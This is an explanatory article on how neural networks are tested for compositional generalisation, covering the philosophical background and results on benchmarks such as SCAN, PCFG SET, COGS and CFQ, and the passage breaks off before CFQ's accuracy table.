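# How to evaluate neural networks on compositionality: the design, testing and sharing of benchmark tasks

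## What is compositionality, and how is a neural network tested for it?

A language or other system of symbols is compositional if the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This is the usual explanation of how people who know the words and grammar of English can understand a sentence that nobody has said before. In artificial intelligence research, compositionality also refers to the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, learn by adjusting numerical weights over many examples, not from grammar rules written by programmers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether such systems can have this ability. Since 2018, researchers have built many test datasets, or benchmarks, to measure it, but the results conflict. The same network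 can score close to 0% on one benchmark and close to 100% on another.

### The principle

The principle of compositionality is often named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, who never stated it. Rudolf Carnap, a former student of Frege's, was the first to do so, according to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024). Carnap intended it for artificial languages suited to mathematics and science, not for natural languages such as German or English. The logician Richard Montague extended it to natural languages and, in 1970, gave it an exact mathematical form.

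Montague's version pairs expressions with meanings. Grammatical rules build longer expressions out of shorter ones, and operations on meanings build complex meanings out of simpler ones. A language is compositional if the assignment of meanings to expressions is a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. With m for the meaning assignment, every grammatical rule F must have a matching operation G such that

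m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), in its 2025 revision, applies this to "Caesar conquered Gaul". F joins the noun phrase "Caesar" to the verb phrase "conquered Gaul". The noun phrase stands for a man and the verb phrase for the set of people who conquered Gaul. G returns true if the man is in the set, so the sentence is true. The same G makes "Cicero conquered Gaul" false, because Cicero is not in the set. A speaker who knows the rule, the operation and the meanings of the phrases doesn't need to memorize the meaning of either sentence.

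Natural languages probably follow the principle of compositionality only in part. Nefdt and Potts (2024) point out in *Compositionality* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) that idioms such as "pull strings" are likely exceptions. They add that the principle alone rules out very little, because a theorist with enough freedom in choosing meanings can make any semantics compositional. Anyone testing for compositionality therefore has to specify beforehand what the parts are and which rules combine them. This is much easier in a small artificial language than in English, which is one reason many benchmarks are artificial.

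### Systematicity, productivity and the challenge of 1988

Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules in new ways. A speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will also understand "the dog is awake". In tests of neural networks, productivity means the ability to handle examples longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Someone who can follow "this is the cat that ate the rat" can also follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and even longer sentences built the same way.

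In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that no native English speaker can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. A learner who had memorised an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. Native speakers do not have such gaps, so the two sentences, and the two thoughts behind them, must consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that an engineer can wire up a network to realise almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, but they objected that nothing in the design guarantees that a network with one ability will have the other. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network, except perhaps in the sense that a network might be the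 hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Russin and colleagues describe a test from the philosopher Gareth Evans that distinguishes a speaker who composes sentences from one who has memorised them. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to join them, while another knows a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. The two are indistinguishable on those hundred sentences. But if both learn a new name, z, from the single sentence Fz, only the speaker who knows the rule will also understand Gz and Hz. Russin and colleagues note that current machine learning tests work in much the same way.

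### A working definition

*Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) defines compositional behavior for an opinion survey of researchers. When humans regard an input as a combination of parts, a model that gives correct outputs for the parts, either alone or in other combinations, must also give a correct output for the whole. The definition applies beyond sentences. For example, a model that knows a route from X to Y and another from Y to Z should also know a route from X to Z.

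The definition applies only to a model that gets the parts right, so getting them wrong does not count as a failure of composition. The model may not have learned the task.

The definition also covers only behaviour, so a network that reached the right answers by some entirely non-linguistic method would satisfy it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) treats systematic behaviour and systematic internal representations as separate matters. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) note in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that several studies have found that networks with compositional representations do not necessarily behave compositionally.

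The definition also covers inputs seen in training, so a network that memorised the right answer to a training example has behaved compositionally on that example, even if it would fail on others. Compositional generalisation is the special case in which the parts of an input appeared in training, but never in that combination. Most research studies this case, and the benchmarks test it.

Two kinds of new combination recur throughout the literature. Moisio and colleagues illustrate both with examples from COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas.

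- Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a grammatical position where it never occurred in training. The training set has "hedgehog" only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test set has it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog").
- Structural generalisation means using a known phrase structure in a position where it never occurred in training. Noun phrases with a prepositional phrase attached occur in training only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and in the test also as subjects ("The pizza in the oven burned").

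### The networks

Three kinds of network are common in this work. A recurrent network reads its input one word at a time and after each word updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, which stores information about the words so far. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops, which helps with long inputs.

A Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, processes the words of a text in parallel. Each layer recomputes the representation of a word as a weighted mixture of the representations of other words, an operation called attention. Nearly all of today's large language models are Transformers.

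A pretrained model is a network trained on a large general corpus, typically to predict the next word of a text, before it is given the test task. This complicates testing, because researchers can rarely control which combinations appeared in that corpus.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the dataset that set off the current wave of tests. A network has to translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn.

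The language has 13 words and 6 actions. A short grammar generates the commands, and a matching set of interpretation rules, similar to Montague's, determines the one correct answer for each. The translation of "x twice" is the translation of x written two times. The translation of "x after y" is the translation of y followed by that of x. "Jump around left" translates to LTURN JUMP four times in a row. The smallest parts of such a task, here words like "jump" and "twice", are called its primitives or atoms, and a combination of them, such as "jump twice", is called a compound.

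The grammar has no recursion, so the number of commands is finite. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can each appear alone or with "left" or "right", and "opposite" or "around" can come before either direction. This gives 28 phrases, and "turn", which always needs a direction, adds 6. Each of these 34 phrases can appear alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A full command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

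Lake and Baroni trained pairs of recurrent networks on the task. An encoder reads the command and updates its hidden state by hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ), where wₜ is the vector for the word at step t. The last state passes to a decoder, which outputs one action at a time until it produces an end marker. Some versions had attention, which lets the decoder use all the encoder's states instead of only the last. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, which differed in the type and size of the recurrent network, the use of attention and the rate of dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

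The score is exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs identical to the correct answer. For "jump twice", JUMP JUMP JUMP is as wrong as an empty output, and even in the longest sequence in the dataset, 48 actions, one wrong action makes the whole output wrong. Scores also depend on chance, because a network starts from random weights and receives its examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so runs that differ only in seed show how stable a score is. Lake and Baroni ran each configuration five times from different random starting weights and reported averages.

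The last step is to split the commands into a training set and a test set. In a random split, both sets come from the same distribution, whereas in a compositional split, the test examples contain combinations that are absent from training. The table gives examples from SCAN's random split and its two best-known compositional splits. The "overall-best" network is a two-layer LSTM without attention that did best across the experiments, and the last column shows the best configuration for each split alone.

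| Split | Examples in the training set | Example in the test set | Overall-best network, 2018 | Best for this split, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (80% training, 20% test) | "jump opposite right after turn opposite right"; "jump right twice after walk around right thrice" | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Add-primitive ("jump") | "jump"; "run"; "run twice"; "walk opposite left and run twice" | "jump twice" | 0.08% | 1.2% |
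| Length (training up to 22 actions, test 24 to 48) | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right" (19 actions) | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" (25 actions) | 13.8% | 20.8% |

Every test command in the random split is new as a whole, but the networks needed surprisingly few examples to handle such commands. With 1% of the commands in training, about 210, the overall-best network got about 5% of the rest right; with 2% it got about 54%, and with 4% about 93%. The test commands differ little from the training commands, though. Even in the 2% version, every test phrase without "and" or "after" also occurs in training, on average eight times, so the network mostly has to join familiar halves, which Lake and Baroni call a "mix-and-match" strategy. Low scores on the random split also need careful interpretation. The simplest recurrent networks, without attention, stayed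 below 1.5%, but they did just as badly on their own training commands, so they had not learned the parts.

The add-primitive split is a version of Evans's test. The network learns "jump" only as a standalone command, which makes up roughly one in ten training presentations, so lack of practice can't explain a failure. It also learns how words such as "twice" and "left" combine with "walk", "run" and "look". It is then tested on combining those words with "jump", and it almost never succeeds. In a typical run, the overall-best network got two composed commands right, and both began with an unmodified "jump".

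The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave a very different result, 90.0% for the overall-best network. The likely reason is that the action LTURN occurs throughout the training set, because commands like "walk left" require it, whereas JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's final states for different commands. The state for "run" was close to that for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network did not represent "jump" as another verb of the same kind.

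One can object that the network had no evidence that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. A person already knows that jumping is an action like walking, but the network starts with no such knowledge. Lake and Baroni tested this objection by adding composed "jump" commands to the training set. The best network for this split reached 38.3% on the other composed "jump" commands after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. So the network does generalise, but gradually, as it sees more examples, whereas a system that had the rule for "twice" would need no composed examples of "jump".

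A network that scores 90% can still behave oddly. In a typical "turn left" run, the overall-best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined something to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding only the longer command.

In the length split, the overall-best network succeeded almost only on the shortest test sequences, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 actions and 26. Some of the errors came from ending the output too early. When Lake and Baroni blocked the end marker until the output had the right length, the overall-best network's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.6%. The best network for this split, a smaller one with attention, improved from 20.8% to 60.2%. These gains suggest that the length split measures both a network's ability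 to compose and its ability to end its output at the right point.

Lake and Baroni also tested the idea outside SCAN, on a small English-to-French translation task. They added the invented sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") to the training data a thousand times, then tested the network on eight other constructions, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated only one correctly, though it got all eight right with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data. Lake and Baroni present this small experiment only as a proof of concept.

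These 2018 scores all come from small recurrent networks that started with random weights and had no other training data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which build up a sentence from windows of neighbouring words, had by then done better on SCAN, though their errors were still unsystematic. Two papers from 2018 also criticised the splits. *Rearranging the Familiar*, by Loula, Baroni and Lake, replaced them with new ones that recombine only familiar words, and *Jump to better conclusions* argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

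## What did the main benchmarks find?

By 2019 researchers had several tests in the style of SCAN but still disagreed about whether neural networks can compose. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Dieuwke Hupkes and three colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to researchers using "compositional" in different senses. They picked five senses from linguistics and philosophy and designed a test for each that suits any task where a network turns one sequence into another.

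### Five tests on one artificial task

Hupkes and colleagues tried the tests out on PCFG SET, an artificial task in which the input names operations on strings of symbols and the correct output is the resulting string. PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each rule, and such a grammar generates the inputs. Six operations take one string: "repeat" writes it twice, for example, "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols, and "echo" doubles the last one. Four take two strings, and of these "append" joins them in order. Operations can nest to any depth, as in this item:

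append swap F G H , repeat I J → H G F I J I J

In this dataset, "swap F G H" gives H G F, "repeat I J" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two results. The grammar's probabilities produce inputs with about the same spread of lengths and nesting depths as the English sentences in a large translation corpus. There are 520 symbols and no string argument occurs twice, so a network gains little by memorising strings. The dataset has about 100,000 examples, 85% of them for training.

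These are the average 2019 scores for an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a Transformer, with three training runs each.

| Test | What is new or different | Measure | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Whole inputs only | Accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Pairs of operations that never stand side by side in training | Accuracy | 53% | 56% | 72% |
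| Productivity | More operations than in any training input | Accuracy | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, easier version | A synonym for an operation, as common in training as the original | Consistency | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, harder version | A synonym that occurs in training only in one-operation inputs | Consistency | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | The network works through the input one operation at a time | Consistency | 46% | 59% | 54% |
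| Overgeneralisation | Training data with a few exceptions to the rules | Peak use of the rule on exceptions | 68% | 79% | 88% |

Accuracy here means exact-match accuracy. Consistency is the share of cases in which a network gives the same output before and after a change that should make no difference, whether or not that output is correct.

All three networks processed inputs with a single operation correctly, so they had learned the individual operations. For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of neighbouring operations from the training data, among them "swap repeat", and tested on inputs containing at least one of the pairs. The two operations in a pair could still occur in the same training input, but not next to each other. The drop of 20 points or more surprised them, because they had designed PCFG SET so that even the random split would require recombination.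 One explanation is that the networks had learned to carry out common pairs of operations in a single step. Such a network could treat "repeat copy swap echo X" as two familiar pairs. It would do well on a random split, where every pair is familiar, but badly on pairs it had not seen in training.

In the productivity test, training inputs had at most eight operations and test inputs had between nine and 35. Long inputs are harder whatever the training data, since each operation is another chance for error, so the networks were compared with others that had trained on long inputs. The networks trained on long inputs scored higher at almost every length. Stopping too early, which caused many of the errors Lake and Baroni's networks made on SCAN's length split, explains less here. The wrong output was a fragment of the right one in 22% of the LSTM's errors and in fewer than 10% of the errors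 of the other two networks.

Substitutivity is the principle that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. To test it, Hupkes and colleagues invented second names for four operations. In the easier version, the new name replaced the old one in a random half of its occurrences. In the harder version, which resembles SCAN's "jump" split, the new name appeared only in inputs with no other operation, about 0.1% of the training set. The Transformer gave the same output for both names 90% of the time in this version, but two outputs can agree simply because both are correct. Among pairs with at least one wrong output, the Transformer's outputs agreed 34% of the time, the LSTM's 14% and the convolutional network's 9%, so none of the networks consistently treated the two names as the same word.

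The localism test checks whether a network gives the same answer when it solves an input in steps as when it gets the whole input at once. In arithmetic, for example, 14 − (2 + 3) equals 9 whether or not one first replaces the bracket with 5. For the input "echo append C , prepend B , A", the network first gets only the innermost part, "prepend B , A", and answers A B. That answer replaces the solved part of the input, the network solves the next part, and so on up to C A B B. About half the time, the final answer differed from the network's answer to the whole input. The convolutional network, which builds its representations from neighbouring symbols, did best.

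Most of the localism errors came from strings of more than five symbols, and no operation was applied directly to more than five in training. A network could get "reverse echo A B C D E" right and "reverse A B C D E E" wrong, although the correct answers are identical. The score therefore depends on length as well as localism. The errors are still informative about what the networks had learned, since an operation like "reverse" shouldn't depend on the length of the string. The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols, while the convolutional network still gave some correct answers at 12 or 13.

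The overgeneralisation test measures how often a network applies a rule to exceptions during training. Children who have picked up the rule for English past tenses sometimes say "goed", and many linguists take such errors as evidence of a rule. Hupkes and colleagues gave four pairs of operations irregular meanings in the training data, so that "echo remove_first A , B C" had the answer A B C instead of the regular B C C. At its peak, the Transformer gave the regular answer for 88% of the exceptions, which suggests that it had the rule at that point. A higher peak isn't necessarily better, because a good learner also has to master the exceptions. The Transformer and the convolutional network went on to do so, while the LSTM often moved from the regular answer to one that was neither regular nor the correct exception. The results depended heavily on how frequent the exceptions were. The scores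 in the table are for exceptions at 0.1% of the rarer operation's occurrences. At 0.5% the networks hardly overgeneralised, and at 0.01% the LSTM and the Transformer never learned the exceptions.

### From English sentences to logical forms

The inputs of PCFG SET have sentence-like structure but no words. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, came closer to English with their sentence-to-formula task, in which "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

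`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The hedgehog is the agent, the one who does the eating, and the cake is the theme, the thing eaten. The asterisk stands for "the".

The sentences again come from a grammar, and its sentence types make up 70–80% of the sentences in natural English texts. The training set has 24,155 examples. The ordinary test set comes from the same distribution, and a generalisation set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap in the training data. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of these as lexical and three as structural.

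Where a lexical case depends on a particular word, that word appears in only one training sentence. For example, "hedgehog" appears once, as a subject. Kim and Linzen defend this choice by noting that children under three have used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it only in active sentences.

They trained a Transformer and two LSTMs of about the same size, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other in both directions. All three scored 96–99% on the ordinary test set. On the generalisation set the Transformer averaged 35%, the left-to-right LSTM 32% and the two-directional LSTM 16%. Five runs that differed only in random seed gave standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, and scores on single cases varied much more. Some cases, with their 2020 averages:

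| Training example | Generalisation example | Transformer | LSTM, left to right | LSTM, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% | 48% | 45% |
| Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| The creature grew Charlie. | Charlie worshipped the cake. | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Jane shipped the cake to John. | Jane shipped John the cake. | 58% | 79% | 7% |
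| The hippo decomposed. | The hippo giggled. | 50% | 87% | 74% |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cockroach and Charlie cases both test a move from object to subject, but names were far harder than common nouns. This is surprising, because a name has the simpler logical form. Kim and Linzen suspect that frequency is the cause, since the dataset has more common nouns than names, and they compare the difference to the gap between "jump" and "turn left" on SCAN.

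The 0% rows are two of the three structural cases. In the third, phrases like "the ball in the bottle on the table" are nested three to 12 levels deep, compared with at most two in training, and no network averaged more than 2%. People also find very deep nesting hard, but they can handle three to five levels, and the networks failed at those depths too.

Deeper sentences also have longer outputs, which makes failures on them harder to interpret. In 90% of the errors on the two depth cases, the network ended its output too soon. The Transformer got only 13% of the long outputs right even in the ordinary test set, so its failure on deep sentences may have little to do with nesting. The left-to-right LSTM's failure is easier to attribute to nesting. LSTMs got 68% of the long ordinary outputs right, but this one got only 2% right on nested phrases such as "in the bottle on the table".

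The "cake on the table" case has a different weakness. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 subjects with a phrase like "on the table" attached, and more than 100 objects with one. The network's training data had no such subjects, and nobody had yet checked whether people could generalize the same way from no examples.

The results for COGS have since become harder to interpret. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced part of the failure to incidental details of the logical formulas. SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS with 17 more structural cases, is now the standard test of structural generalisation, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*. Results also depend on the output language. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) tested an LSTM, a Transformer and the pretrained model Llama 2 on translating artificial English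 sentences into Japanese. Structural cases were again harder than lexical ones, but the networks did well on some patterns that earlier networks had handled badly when the output was a logical formula.

### Composition in ordinary translation

Grammars generate all of these datasets, so every input has exactly one right answer and its parts mean the same thing everywhere. But in an ordinary sentence such as "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the reader needs the first half to know that the dates are fruit. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, distinguish local from global composition. In local composition, the meaning of a phrase depends only on its own parts, just as (3 + 5) is 8 in any sum. In global composition, the rest of the sentence can help to determine what a part means. SCAN and PCFG SET reward only local composition,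 but a translator who relied on it alone would get idioms and ambiguous words wrong.

Dankers and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on PCFG SET, rebuilt three of its five tests for English–Dutch translation. They trained Transformers on 69 million sentence pairs of real text, on an eighth of that, and on about one million pairs, with five seeds for each size. They then measured the models' consistency. If a change to one part of the input shouldn't affect another part, the translation of that other part should stay the same. They couldn't reuse two methods from the artificial tests, because nobody can cleanly hold out chosen combinations from a corpus of real text, and exact-match accuracy makes no sense when a sentence has many good translations.

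The systematicity test joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and compared the translations of the second. With natural second sentences and the full training data, the second translation stayed the same 72% of the time when one noun in the first sentence changed, but only 47% of the time when the whole first sentence was replaced. For networks trained on a million sentence pairs, the figures were 58% and 25%. Translations of simple template sentences were more consistent, staying the same up to 82% of the time even with a completely different first sentence.

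To test substitutivity without invented synonyms, the researchers swapped 20 pairs of British and American variants, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", in natural sentences. The whole translation stayed the same in 37% of cases for the smallest training set and 63% for the largest. The translation of the swapped word stayed the same more often, in 61% and 85% of cases, so much of the change happened elsewhere in the sentence. Some changes were mistakes. In "The child admires the king that eats the donut", models occasionally translated "donut" as "ezel", which is Dutch for donkey, but they didn't make this mistake with the spelling "doughnut".

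The overgeneralisation test used 20 idioms as the exceptions. "By heart", for example, is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head") in Dutch, so the word "hart" ("heart") in the output shows that a network translated word for word. During training, the networks first produced strings of common Dutch words, then literal translations, and only later the real idioms, following the same course as on PCFG SET. Networks trained on less data remained more literal at the end. When the researchers put each idiom among ten random words, even a network that normally translated idioms well translated nearly all of them literally.

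Low consistency doesn't always mean bad translation, so Dankers and colleagues sorted a sample of the inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the differences involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were acceptable rephrasings, such as "atleet" instead of "sporter" for "athlete", and 16% came from ambiguous English, such as "director" of a company or of a film. The rest were formatting differences. Errors made up 59% of the differences for networks trained on the smallest dataset and 27% for those trained on the largest. A raw consistency score therefore exaggerates the failures, especially for networks trained on the most data. The rephrasings are still somewhat concerning, because the researchers found nothing in the changed input that would explain them.

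Dankers and colleagues found that networks trained on more data were more consistent. They see this as a problem because composition should let a learner manage with few examples, yet the networks with the fewest examples composed least. The networks could translate both locally and globally but often used the wrong approach, changing a sentence because of an unrelated neighbour and then translating an idiom word for word. The researchers asked for new benchmarks on real data that test both kinds of composition and separate harmful inconsistency from harmless variation. Kim and Linzen acknowledge a related gap in COGS, which tests whether a network extends a pattern but not whether it avoids extending it too far. For instance, English speakers say "Jane shipped John the cake" but not "Emma donated the museum the book".

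### Which network fails which test

On SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS, networks did far better on a random split than on compositional ones. The ranking of networks was much less consistent. On PCFG SET the Transformer came first in every test except localism and beat the LSTM by 19 points on systematicity. On COGS it was only three points ahead of the left-to-right LSTM, less than the spread between seeds, but the two differed widely on particular sentence types. The Transformer was far better at turning active verbs into passives. The LSTM was far better at sentences like "Jane shipped John the cake" and at working out whether a subject does the action, as in "the hippo giggled", or undergoes it, as in "the hippo decomposed".

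The networks' average accuracies diverged again when Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples of each critical word from one to 100, rising to 63% for the Transformer, 54% for the left-to-right LSTM and 50% for the two-directional one. Both LSTMs then beat the Transformer on the cockroach case, with 97% and 98% against 86%. But when a common noun appeared in the training data only as an isolated word, as "jump" does in SCAN, neither LSTM ever used it correctly as a subject, while the Transformer did so 83% of the time.

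Exact-match accuracy also doesn't show how the networks fail. On COGS, the LSTMs' wrong outputs differed from the correct formula by 11 to 14 symbols on average, and the Transformer's by 42. For "A balloon was blessed", an LSTM might produce a well-formed formula in which someone inflates the balloon. In 12% of its errors, the Transformer produced an ill-formed formula, often because it left off the last bracket.

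These results don't establish a ranking of architectures. Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune their networks for PCFG SET and warn against taking the scores as general claims about LSTMs or Transformers. Kim and Linzen also tried a larger Transformer on COGS, with nearly five times as many parameters. It averaged 20% on the generalisation set, 15 points below the smaller Transformer, with a standard deviation of 26 points across five seeds.

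## How can a test make only the combination new?

Neural networks score far lower on compositional splits than on random ones, but the drop is evidence about composition only if nothing except the combinations has changed. A low score can have other causes if the test sentences are also longer than the training sentences or full of words that were rare in training. Researchers chose what to hold out in the early splits by intuition. Since 2019 they have also had formal methods, which measure how much the parts and the combinations differ between training and test and then search for a suitable split.

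### Splits made by hand

The simplest method is to train the network on a word only in isolation and test it on combinations containing that word, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump" in SCAN. Even if the bare command is repeated many times in training, the word appears there in only one context, but in many in the test. Differences in training set size also confound comparisons between held-out words. Networks did much better on "turn left" than on "jump", but *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) points out that the "turn left" split keeps 94% of the data for training, against 63% for "jump".

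Another method is to hold out a template, a pattern that different words can fill. Loula, Baroni and Lake did this for SCAN in 2018, with "jump around right" as the new phrase, according to *Compositionality decomposed*. In the same year, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed a template split for questions about databases. They replaced the names in each database query with placeholders and kept all queries with the same pattern on the same side of the split. Every test pattern is then new as a whole, but almost all of its pieces may be familiar, and the split doesn't measure how much is new.

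In a length split, length and combination change together. SCAN's test command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs more actions than any training command, and it also joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase for the first time. Either change could cause a wrong answer. Length splits also measure length in different ways. SCAN's split uses output length, while *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) put the longest questions into the test set when it divided Spider, a collection of English questions with matching database queries.

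### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers and colleagues replaced these intuitions with a calculation they call distribution-based compositionality assessment. It applies to datasets like SCAN, where a program generates every example from known rules. The atoms are the individual rules. For each example, the program records which rules it applies and how those applications depend on one another. The compounds are parts of that record in which several rules combine in a particular way.

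An ideal split then has to meet two conditions. Every atom in the test set must also occur in training, with a similar frequency, and the compounds must be distributed as differently as possible. Let pₖ be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Keysers and colleagues compare the two distributions, P and Q, with the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

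The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different α for atoms and compounds:

- atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C₀.₅
- compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C₀.₁

The exponent α controls how much the exact training shares matter. At 0.5, training and test shares count equally, and any mismatch in frequency raises the divergence. This suits atoms, whose frequencies should match. At 0.1, the size of a training share makes little difference unless it is zero. For example, 0.4^0.1 is 0.91 and 0.01^0.1 is still 0.63, but 0^0.1 is 0. This suits compounds, because whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often. As α approaches zero, compound divergence approaches the share of the test set's compounds that never occur in training.

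Suppose, for example, that each question combines one of two question forms, "Who …?" or "Did …?", with one of two verbs, "direct" or "produce". There are two possible training sets, A and B, and one test set, each with ten questions.

| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Did … produce …? | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Who produced …? | 1 | 0 | 4 |
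| Did … direct …? | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each question contains two atoms, a form and a verb. In all three sets, each of the four atoms occurs five times, a quarter of the total. So C₀.₅ = 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 1, and atom divergence is 0 for both training sets.

For training set A, the compound shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, against 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 in the test set:

C₀.₁ = 2 × (0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + 2 × (0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9) ≈ 0.230 + 0.696 = 0.926

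Compound divergence is therefore about 0.07. For training set B, the last two terms vanish:

C₀.₁ = 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) ≈ 0.235

Changing only two of the ten training questions has raised compound divergence to about 0.77. With α = 0.5, the divergence would have been 0.20 before the change and 0.55 after it. The lower exponent used here reduces the penalty for compounds that are merely rare in training and increases it for ones that are missing.

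Real examples contain many overlapping compounds, and a small one may occur only because it is part of a larger one. To avoid double counting, Keysers and colleagues give each compound a weight. If a compound only ever occurs inside one particular larger compound, its weight is 0. If the larger compound that most often contains it accounts for 60% of its occurrences, its weight is 0.4. There are too many compounds to use them all, so they keep only those with the highest total weights.

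A greedy search finds the split, starting with empty training and test sets and adding examples to each in turn. It always picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and sometimes removes one to undo an early choice that led to a dead end. Some choices, including the first example, are random, so the search can produce many different splits with the same divergences. In a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, compound divergence is as high as the search can get it while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues used only half of each dataset, 40% for training and 10% for validation and testing, as a compromise between high divergence and a large training set.

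The same formulas can measure splits made by other methods. Keysers and colleagues did this for SCAN and for their own dataset, CFQ, and also made three MCD splits of each.

| Split | CFQ, atoms | CFQ, compounds | SCAN, atoms | SCAN, compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Longer outputs in the test | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Longer inputs in the test | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
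| New output templates in the test | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| New input templates in the test | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| MCD | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

The template splits keep the atom distributions of the training and test sets almost identical, but on CFQ their compound divergence is close to zero because the new templates consist of familiar compounds. The length splits raise both compound and atom divergence. SCAN's original "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit for an MCD split.

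### CFQ and the accuracy of three networks

Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with queries that retrieve the answers from Freebase, a large public database of facts. The network has to translate each question into its query, which is written in the database language SPARQL. An easy question is "What did [Commerzbank] acquire?", and a harder one is "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" Before training, Keysers and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as M0, so that the network wouldn't also have to learn to recognise names.

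They designed the dataset around the splitting method. It has 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, but they used as few as they could for the range of English it covers, so that most of the variety comes from combining rules. No rule contains an "if … then" condition, so each one works the same way wherever it applies. They picked a sample from a much larger pool of generated questions, with as many different rule combinations as possible and an even spread from simple to complex. The resulting questions are somewhat artificial. One is about someone's "spouse and parent", because errors in Freebase make 502 entities both the spouse and the parent of another.

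They trained three networks on about 96,000 CFQ questions and 8,000 SCAN commands: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They trained each network five times on each split. These are the mean exact-match accuracies from 2019:

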